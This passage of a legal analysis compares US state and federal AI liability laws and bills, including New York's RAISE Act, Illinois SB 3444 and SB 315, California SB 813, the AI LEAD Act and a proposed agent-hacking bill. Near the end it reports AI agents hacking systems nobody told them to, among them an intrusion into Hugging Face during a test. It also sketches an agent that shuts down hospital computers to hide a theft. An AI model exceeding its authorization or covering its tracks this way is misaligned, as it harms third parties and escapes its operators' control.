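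The clause also differed from product liability law in how it applied to open-weight models. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory owner had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker's hand was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because someone else had substantially altered a safe product after the sale. A developer whose model had safeguards until a criminal removed them would have wanted to rely on that rule. But the clause's test was whether reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated what followed, not whether the model was safe when it left the developer, and keeping the weights private is one such measure. The developer's position is uncertain even under product liability law. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift that its maker had designed to be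 usable without its overhead guard, and published weights are plainly open to modification.

The condition might also have protected the most dangerous releases. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its model was excellent at designing pathogens and that no known safeguard reliably prevented it from doing so. If the developer released the model anyway and an attack followed, it could have argued that no design, security measure or protocol would have prevented the attack, because the only effective precaution was not to release the model. The Attorney General would have replied that a sensible safety protocol includes a rule for when to withhold a model. That is a much better reading, because S6953-B separately banned unreasonably risky releases, and the ban would have been nearly useless if it applied only to models that could be made safe. But the sponsors could have prevented the argument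 by adding the words "or by withholding the model".

The wording of the condition was also ambiguous. In the statute, the words "and could have been reasonably prevented or mitigated" have no subject of their own. The nearest possible subject is the intervening actor's *conduct*, but it makes more sense to speak of mitigating a *harm*. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a supporter's guide to the bill, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) took the words to refer to the harm.

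The difference between a reading based on conduct and one based on harm could matter if a terrorist was determined to keep trying. A refusal from the model would not have changed his conduct, since he would have kept looking for help, but it might have prevented the deaths. A developer would have preferred the reading based on conduct. The Attorney General could have answered that the relevant conduct was inflicting the harm, not merely attempting it, which would make the two readings nearly equivalent.

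### Who would have had to prove the conditions

S6953-B did not assign the burden of proof. The plaintiff would have been the Attorney General, and a civil plaintiff normally has to prove every element of the claim. If the case depended on a critical harm or the risk of one, the Attorney General would probably have had to prove all three conditions, because they were part of the definition of critical harm.

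That would have been a considerable advantage for developers. California's instruction on criminal acts requires the defendant to prove that it could not have foreseen the crime, whereas the New York clause would have required the state to prove that the crime was foreseeable, and perhaps that it was probable. The words "shall not be deemed to result" from the developer's activities "unless" the conditions are met suggest that a harm is excluded unless someone proves those conditions. The Attorney General could still have argued that the clause was an exception, and that the party who relies on an exception should have to prove it.

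Other parts of the bill would have eased the burden. Developers had to describe in detail, in their safety protocols, how they tested whether people could misuse or modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. They also had to keep test results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and give the Attorney General access to the protocol on request. Records showing that a company had found a dangerous ability and considered a safeguard against it would have been good evidence that the harm was foreseeable and preventable.

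Proving that an attack was probable would have been the hardest part. Companies can measure whether a model gives correct instructions for a weapon much more easily than they can estimate how many people want to build one.

### What the clause would have limited

Like SB 1047, S6953-B required large developers to do more than publish a plan. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol and "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Section 1421(2) banned deployment that would create such a risk. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

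The Attorney General could seek a court order or a civil penalty for a violation of these duties, even if there had been no attack and nobody had been hurt. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company with no written protocol would have broken the law whatever a criminal later did, so it could not have used the clause as a defense.

The clause would have mattered most to the ban on deployment and the duty to have safeguards. To apply it before a release, a court would have had to imagine possible attackers and ask whether each attack would meet the three conditions. The conditions' past-tense wording makes this awkward, because it reads as though the crime has already happened. Mowshowitz described the definition as a way of telling a developer "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". That is a fair description of a case brought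 after an attack, but it fits less well with a ban meant to prevent one.

Five days after the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged Governor Hochul to veto it (CCIA, 2025). CCIA argued that developers would be responsible for how third parties used their tools "even when developers have no control over those uses". The preventability condition largely answers this objection, because an attack was not a critical harm if the developer could not reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. CCIA's warning that the bill could discourage open-weight releases was stronger.

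An article on the technology policy site Project DISCO objected on more theoretical grounds. It argued that legislators should give duties to the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and that the bill put them all on developers. In cases of deliberate misuse, the least-cost avoider is the criminal, but a law that relies on criminals to stop does not prevent much, so the choice is between the developer and the businesses that build products on its model. A business that sells a chemistry assistant may well know its customers better than the developer does. But only the developer decides whether to train the model to refuse dangerous requests before anyone else has access to it, and the preventability condition made the developer responsible only for reasonable precautions of that sort.

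### Contracts and the right to blame someone else

Like SB 1047, the March bill would have voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability for violating the act, or shifted it to another person in exchange for access to the developer's products.

S6953-B, the June text, did not contain this ban, so a developer could have tried to make a business customer reimburse it for a penalty, though a court might have refused to enforce such a term on other grounds. CCIA still complained in June that the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers used to manage risk, and Project DISCO objected that the bill overrode contracts. Both objections applied to the March text but not to the text the legislature passed.

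The sponsors also added § 1422(3), which helped developers. It preserved a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" might be responsible for harm resulting from a critical harm or a violation of the act. The developer could have blamed a terrorist, a careless business customer or faulty equipment.

This provision is weaker than it looks because it only allowed a developer to argue that a third party was responsible. It did not guarantee that the argument would succeed or make the third party's responsibility a complete defense. The drafting was also odd. It read "Nothing in this *subdivision*" shall prevent the assertion, but the subdivision contained nothing else, so the sponsors presumably meant the whole act.

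In a penalty case, the right to blame someone else would have helped a developer mainly by reducing the penalty, which the court had to base on the severity of the violation. For example, a developer that had skipped a required test might have argued that a later attack was the work of an exceptionally skilled criminal and did not make its own violation more serious.

### The signing and the amendment

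The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until December 9, 2025, and she signed it ten days later. In New York, a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it after legislators agree to change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul as saying she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". She signed S6953-B, including the clause on intervening human actors, but everyone involved expected to replace that text.

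The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Hochul had pushed for much lower penalties. Companies had also wanted up to 15 days to report incidents, closer to California's rule, but did not get it.

Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed the Senate version, S8828, on March 27. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article that S6953-B had created and replaces it with one that mostly follows SB 53.

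S6953-B was to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27. By its own terms, the first text was therefore in force between those dates, including the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the clause on intervening actors.

The amendment moved the start date to January 1, 2027, and that change took effect immediately. Its purpose was obviously that developers should have no duties under the act until 2027, and a court would be likely to respect that. One could still argue that legislators cannot postpone the start of a law that has already started, in which case the first text would remain in force until the new article replaces it. A suit over something a developer did during those eight days is possible in theory but very unlikely.

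### What the amendment removed and kept

The amended act contains no clause on intervening human actors. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as SB 53's.

| | S6953, March 2025 (superseded draft) | S6953-B, June 2025 (signed, then superseded) | Amended act (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | At least 100 | At least 100 | More than 50, in a single incident |
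| Link between developer and harm | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Extra test when a human inflicts the harm | "Substantially easier or more likely" | Substantial factor, probable consequence and preventability | None |
| Deployment at unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Contract terms that shift liability | Void | No rule | No rule |
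| Right to blame someone else | No provision | § 1422(3) | § 1427(3) |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, called the new definition a "broad standard" because it dropped "probable consequence" and "substantial factor". The definition is broad because it requires a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable and material, but does not require the attack to be probable or preventable. A developer must therefore plan for attacks it does not yet know how to stop, and report an attack even if no reasonable safeguard would have stopped it.

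The amended act as a whole is much milder, however. It does not ban dangerous releases or directly require safeguards. Legislators removed a clause that would have protected developers, along with the main duties it would have protected them from. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact", which is accurate only because the duties legislators removed went beyond transparency.

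The deletion is weak evidence of what "materially contribute" means. New York's legislators replaced the entire article with text modeled on California's, which suggests they wanted the two states' laws to match, and nothing in the amendment indicates that they objected to the substantial factor test in particular. A future attorney general might still argue that they considered that test and rejected it, so "materially contribute" must require less.

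A developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm survived as § 1427(3). The clause now begins "Nothing in this *article*", which corrects the earlier error, and it refers to harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that SB 53 has no such provision. The difference is limited, because SB 53 does not stop a developer from making the same argument, and the New York provision still does not require the argument to succeed.

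It will also rarely help against a penalty, because violations of the amended act, like those of SB 53, do not depend on who carried out an attack. At most, a company could try to argue that the criminal's role made its own violation less severe. The act still creates no private right of action, and § 1424 preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so the provision matters more for how courts treat private suits under the common law.

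### The duties from January 2027

The most extensive duties will fall on large frontier developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act defines these developers by annual revenue of more than $500 million rather than by spending on computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework that covers the same topics as the one SB 53 requires. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" those topics, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how a company "approaches" them. Gluck thinks "handles" may suggest slightly more attention to what a company actually does, but neither law sets a minimum standard for preventing misuse.

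The reporting rule differs more from California's. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent risks of death or serious injury is the same as California's.

The "reasonable belief" standard could matter for misuse because a developer will often learn about an attack from the news. Suppose police announce that the suspects in a large nerve agent attack used a certain chatbot, and its developer finds detailed instructions in their chat logs. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that its model had materially contributed, rather than wait for a trial to establish exactly how much the instructions helped.

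The amended act requires developers to report fewer kinds of misuse than S6953-B, the June text, would have. Under S6953-B, the theft or malicious use of a model's weights was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act follows SB 53, under which a theft is reportable only once it has led to death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft before anyone is hurt. It will have three days to report an attack made possible by stolen weights.

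Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and only against large frontier developers. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Section 1427 of the amended act provides only for civil penalties, although Gluck's comparison also lists court orders, as in the June text.

Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts with the new office, renew it at least every two years, and share the cost of running the program. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

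Unlike SB 53, the amended act gives a regulator general power to make rules. Section 1429 lets the office adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements where these would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps require developers to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt yet. It probably could not bring back the ban on unreasonably risky releases, since legislators removed it.

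## Proposals to limit developers' liability for misuse

The laws enacted in California and New York leave victims' ordinary negligence claims in place. Some other bills would have limited those claims by giving developers a safe harbor, which would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions, such as publishing a safety plan or passing an outside inspection.

Three bills since 2025 have proposed limiting developers' liability for misuse. The table lists the versions of California's SB 813 in separate rows because the bill changed so much in the legislature.

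| Bill | Who gains protection | Against what | What defeats the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 (not passed) | Frontier developers | Liability for critical harms | Intent, recklessness, or failing to publish and follow a safety protocol |
| California SB 813, March 2025 (superseded draft) | Anyone sued over a certified model | Claims for injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct |
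| California SB 813, May 2025 (superseded draft) | The developer of a certified model | A finding of carelessness in such claims | Contrary evidence |
| California SB 813, September 2026 (enacted) | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable |
| RISE Act, 2025 (pending in Congress) | Developers of AI tools that professionals use | Claims over the tools' errors in work for clients | Recklessness, willful misconduct or out-of-date documents |

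### Illinois SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on February 4, 2026. The bill applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It would have shielded such a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a summary of its risk assessments when the model came out.

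The definition of critical harm closely resembled the one in New York's first RAISE Act and had the same thresholds, including 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York used the definition to specify the harms developers had to prevent, but Illinois used it to specify the harms they would not be liable for. A developer in Illinois would therefore be better off if a disaster met the definition.

Oddly, the families of people killed by a terrorist who made a nerve agent with a model's help could have sued the developer for negligence as usual if he had killed 90 people, but not if he had killed 100. The bill's supporters could have replied that a company most needs protection from claims that might bankrupt it, but those are also the claims with the most victims.

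The shield would not have protected developers from lawsuits over an attack in which a hacker directed each stage, because the category for a model's own criminal conduct covered only models acting with "no meaningful human intervention". Similar wording in SB 53 instead reduces developers' obligations, since they do not have to plan for hacking that a person supervises.

In weapons cases, SB 3444 would have protected negligent developers where the superseding-cause defense is weakest. Suppose a developer tests its model carelessly, fails to notice that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and releases it. A terrorist then uses the model to make the agent and kills 300 people. In an ordinary negligence suit, the developer's superseding-cause defense would probably fail under section 449 of the Restatement. Under SB 3444, the developer would not have needed that defense, because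 negligence short of recklessness would not have removed its immunity. Even the 2005 statute that protects gun makers allows some negligence suits.

Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that released the model after its own tests had revealed the nerve agent problem should have lost the shield. But the exception applied only to developers that recklessly "cause" a critical harm, while the definition of critical harm also included harms that a model "materially enabled". A developer could have argued that it had merely enabled the attack and that the terrorist had caused it. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because accepting it would have meant that the exception almost never applied in weapons cases. The drafters could have avoided the problem by using the same words in the exception and the definition.

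The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the company's testing, thresholds, safeguards and monitoring, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The company had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. If its staff later broke the protocol's commitments on monitoring by ignoring repeated warnings that a user was making a weapon, the company might still have kept its immunity unless their conduct was reckless.

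A developer with a similar protocol could also gain the same protection by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Section 25 also treated a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 would arguably have qualified, in which case the largest companies could have gained immunity in Illinois for paperwork that California already required. That weakens the case for the bill as an incentive, because the companies would have had to do little more in return.

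PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and calls this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Critics described the bill as unusually permissive. According to the legislative record in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a committee vote.

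### California's SB 813

SB 813 began with a similar bargain but relied on private inspectors. Dean Ball (2025) set out the theory in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers would volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies. Developers that met a "heightened standard of care" would be protected from tort suits over their users' misuse. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of the inspectors.

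Senator Jerry McNerney's bill went further than Ball's proposal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 draft, a developer whose model was certified at the time of the injury would have had a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, whether someone had misused the model or it had malfunctioned. Only intentional misconduct would have defeated the defense, so the draft would have protected even a reckless developer.

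The proposal would also have made victims bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes. If a certifier and a developer had both carelessly overlooked a model's ability to design pathogens, and an attack had followed, the Attorney General could have revoked the certifier's authority, but the victims would have had no claim against the developer. A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that the defense would have held even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

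Unusually, the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, opposed the draft alongside three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The trade groups' published objections were about how certification would work. The Chamber of Commerce thought that the Attorney General lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers and that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet wanted California to use existing international standards bodies. Fathom and 21 individuals were the only listed supporters, although a group of academics and civil society experts also wrote in favor of the bill.

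At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. This removed most of the immunity. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, and under the amendment the plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. An expert's testimony that the developer had skipped an obvious test might have been enough. The presumption also did not affect causation, so a developer that blamed a criminal would still have had to prove that it could not have foreseen the crime.

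The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). But BillTrack50 (2025) lists that version as held in committee on May 23.

SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, without a safe harbor. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. Under § 8898.4(b), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place in line with the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

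That provision lets a developer show a jury that it invited outside scrutiny, but it could help victims too. If an auditor had warned the developer that its model gave useful advice on nerve agents, the developer would find it very hard to prove, as California's instruction on criminal acts requires, that it could not have foreseen a nerve agent attack. The result is close to what the Consumer Attorneys asked for in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

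OpenAI supported the final bill and a companion measure on registering AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared that a separate California regime would add to a patchwork of rules. By then the bill no longer offered developers immunity, so these positions are little evidence of what either organization thought of the original bargain.

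### The RISE Act

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), Senator Lummis's RISE Act, would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability, but only for "errors" that their product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, is using it to serve a client. It therefore has little to do with third-party misuse. In return for the immunity, a developer must publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behavior, and must tell professionals about its known limitations. The developer loses the immunity if it acts recklessly or commits willful misconduct, or if it proximately causes the harm by failing to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw.

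If a terrorist used a model's correct recipe for a nerve agent in an attack, the victims could still sue the developer, because the terrorist would not be a professional serving a client and the recipe would not be an error.

The bill could still protect a developer whose model fails to detect somebody else's crime. If the doctor in *Landeros* had relied on an AI tool that misread the beaten child's X-rays, the RISE Act could have protected the tool's developer, even if the developer had built it carelessly. The doctor would have remained liable. But nobody misuses the model in that example, and the bill does not protect a developer whose model helped the attacker.

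Senator Cynthia Lummis's office correctly said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the RISE Act does not create "blanket immunity for AI". The Act has attracted little visible support in Congress. AIP's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action since Lummis introduced the bill.

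### What a safe harbor is worth

Supporters of safe harbors mainly want certainty. In a negligence case, a jury decides after a disaster whether the developer's precautions were good enough, and the developer cannot predict what the jury will decide. That uncertainty could discourage even a careful company from releasing a useful model. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favored the original SB 813 because it would make liability more predictable and reward developers for cooperating early, instead of leaving courts to work out the rules.

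A safe harbor can also lead developers to disclose information and take precautions before harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit would come too late. Under Ball's proposal, a developer would have to satisfy an outside body in advance. Because the scheme was voluntary, Ball offered developers protection from misuse suits as an incentive to join.

Limiting developers' liability can leave victims without compensation. An attacker is often dead or in prison and rarely has the money to compensate hundreds of families, so the developer may be the only defendant able to pay. SB 3444 would have shielded the developer from liability without creating a fund for victims. The Judiciary Committee objected to immunity in general on this ground, writing that it makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for.

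The committee also thought SB 813 would weaken companies' incentives to be careful. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for dangers that the certifier had not asked about. It might even prefer not to look, since knowledge of a danger could later help prove misconduct. SB 3444 would have created a similar problem, because a company that never discovered a risk could not have consciously ignored it.

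Competition between certifiers could make this worse. Ball wanted several private certifiers so that they could try different methods, and included safeguards against a "race to the bottom". The committee doubted that the bill's safeguards would work, because certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. The March draft also let each applicant audit its own independence from the industry.

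How much immunity adds depends on how strict the certifier is. If certification requires more than reasonable care, a certified developer will seldom be negligent, and it can use the certificate as evidence if it is sued. Immunity would still save it some legal costs and protect it from mistaken verdicts. But immunity matters most when the certifier has missed something that a reasonable developer would have caught, and in those cases there is little reason to deny the victims compensation. A rebuttable presumption therefore seems better than complete immunity, although fewer developers may volunteer for certification. Business groups opposed SB 813 even though it offered a complete defense.

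Supporters could answer that lawsuits are a poor way to prevent the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion loses everything whether it owes victims $100 billion or $1 trillion, so the threat of damages does not fully reflect the harm it might do. This is a good reason to require precautions before release, but it does not justify immunity, since a legislature can require precautions and still let victims sue.

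### The law Illinois enacted

Illinois chose to regulate developers without protecting them from lawsuits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to adopt a comprehensive frontier AI law on the same basic template. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for all three because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

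The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It therefore treats misuse the same way, with the same gap for hackers who supervise their models. The bill has no clause on intervening human actors.

As in New York, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The maximum penalties for large frontier developers also match New York's, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but some of the main duties start a year later.

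The most important addition is an annual independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028. Legislators removed similar requirements from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls and check whether it is following the act and its own safety framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that has promised very little about misuse could pass.

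Passing would not give the developer immunity. Section 25(d) of the Senate's text creates no private right of action, but section 30 preserves existing duties, rights and remedies under other law. Families of people killed with a model's help could still sue for negligence, and the developer could still argue that the killer's crime was a superseding cause.

The audits could make such a case easier to prove. The company has to publish a redacted copy of each report and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. If an auditor had found that the company skipped tests of whether the model would help with nerve agents, the families could ask a court to order the company to hand over the full report, then use it as evidence that the company had been careless and had known about the risk.

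## Proposals to make developers pay for misuse

Other legislators want to make developers easier to sue. Two such bills, the AI LEAD Act and Rhode Island's S 358, date from 2025. Two more federal proposals followed in October 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies' systems. None of the four is law. The 2026 proposals respond mainly to agents that did harm nobody had asked for, which is a different problem from third-party misuse.

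### Criminals and runaway agents

A Senate subcommittee heard about both problems on September 30, 2026. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described a case of misuse in which a model guided attackers into a water facility's control network. Senators were more interested in a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone at the company telling them to.

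Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* conflated misuse with attacks by AI agents acting on their own. It reported that senators wanted makers and users to be liable for "the misuse of these systems", to encourage them to combat attacks by "rogue AI agents". But the two raise different legal difficulties. After an attack like the one on the water facility, prosecutors can charge the attackers, and the developer can argue that their crime was a superseding cause. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had no outside criminal to blame, and California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI's autonomy instead. Prosecutors, however, could not point to a human who had intended the crime.

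One attack can include both harm the user intended and harm the user didn't. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to copy a hospital's patient records, and the agent also shuts down the hospital's computers to hide what it did. The thief intended the theft but may not have thought of the shutdown. A law limited to harm that no user intended would have to treat the two separately.

| Proposal | What makes the developer liable | Link to the harm | Who may sue | If the user meant the harm |
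|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (pending in Congress) | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | "A proximate cause" | Attorneys general, individuals and classes | Both user and developer can be liable |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (announced October 2026) | Weak safeguards, if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Hacking by the agent | Attorneys general; victims' rights uncertain | Both can be liable |
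| CLAIM Act (discussion draft, October 2026) | Strict liability | Harm caused by the developer's agent | People harmed | Depends on the final text |
| Rhode Island S 358 (2025, not passed) | Strict liability | Factual and proximate cause | Injured people who were not users | Developer not liable under the bill |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Its findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots, so the sponsors were thinking largely of harm to users. But the text also covers strangers whom a user attacks.

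Section 101 of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* offers four routes to liability. A claimant can prove that the developer designed the product carelessly, that it was careless about instructions or warnings, that it broke an express promise about the product, or that the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical device law, observes that the bill adopts familiar product liability doctrines with significant changes and omits a separate claim for manufacturing defects. That omission matters little for misuse, because the complaint is nearly always about design.

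Only the last route imposes strict liability. The developer is liable for a dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care", and foreseeable misuse does not excuse it. But the claimant still has to show that the product was defective, and the bill does not define a defect. A model is not obviously defective because it gave a gunman the times when a building was busiest, though it is much easier to call a model defective if it gives a novice a working protocol for a nerve agent when competing models refuse.

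A claimant who alleges careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The bill applies that requirement to carelessness claims and does not mention it for strict liability claims, so a lawyer for the victims would probably bring both and argue that the strict liability claim needs no alternative design. The developer would reply that nobody can judge a design defective without comparing it to another.

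The bill treats the criminal as a "deployer", which means anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes. A deployer who intentionally misuses the product contrary to its intended use is liable as if it were the developer, provided the misuse is "*the* proximate cause" of the harm. The developer is liable if its own failure was "*a* proximate cause".

A developer could argue from these words that its own failure cannot be a proximate cause if the gunman's misuse is *the* proximate cause. Section 302(c) makes that reading unlikely, because it lets claimants sue both parties when both contributed. But the bill leaves courts to decide what counts as a proximate cause, and it does not expressly abolish the superseding-cause defense.

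The same section is unclear about how much a victim can collect from each defendant. It makes the developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable *for the portion of harm*" that each one's conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect all damages from either defendant, but "portion of harm" suggests that each pays only its own share. Under that reading, if a jury assigned 90 percent of the responsibility to a gunman who is dead or has no money, the victims' families might recover only 10 percent of their losses from the developer.

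Open-weight developers would get little protection. A developer escapes strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", but a change counts as substantial only if the developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate it. Developers who publish weights now know that somebody will remove the model's refusals, so that change would probably not count. The original model's abilities would also have contributed to any later attack, so the modification would rarely be the sole cause.

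Under the bill, individuals, classes of individuals, the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general can sue in federal court. Companies apparently cannot, because the bill defines a "person" to include corporations but gives the right to sue to an "individual". The section headings, however, refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Read literally, the bill would let a patient sue after a hack but would not let a hospital company bring its own claim.

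Unlike the frontier safety laws, the bill has no computing or revenue threshold, and it defines an AI system broadly enough to cover much ordinary software. Durbin argues, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Josh Hawley's office, that letting victims sue will force AI companies to design with safety in mind. The sponsors' summary, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that the bill does not prescribe particular steps. Developers are therefore free to find the cheapest precaution but unsure what would be enough.

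### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. It covers a criminal who sends software to break in, but it is a poor fit for a company whose AI agents break in unprompted. Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the current CFAA to address such hacks.

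Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He told Johnson that a company could plead ignorance the first time its agents hacked someone, but not after several such incidents. This would be a strong argument in a negligence case. It is weaker in a criminal case, because Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. A company may know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing about a particular break-in when it happens.

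Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as already introduced. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators planned to introduce it.

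The bill would amend the CFAA to set different standards for operators and developers. As 葉 summarizes it, an operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

The developer's standard is close to negligence. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) instead describes Hawley's plan, announced two days earlier, as liability for "reckless design". The difference is large in a criminal law, because criminal punishment would be unusually severe for a company that should have known about a risk but may never have thought of it. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

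To be liable for third-party misuse, a developer would need to know only that its agent can hack, not about the attacker or the attack. Frontier developers routinely test for that ability, so most could not deny knowing about it, and the dispute would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. The standard for the developer does not depend on the customer's intent, so if a customer deliberately used an agent to attack a hospital, the customer would be liable for the crime and the developer could also be liable if its safeguards were too weak.

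The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, but it is less clear whether victims could. The CFAA already lets people who suffer damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, but it bars suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Unless Congress changed that sentence, a developer would argue that it bars suits over missing safeguards. LaCasse reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested at the September hearing that Congress add a private right of action against developers and deployers for cyberattacks by AI agents.

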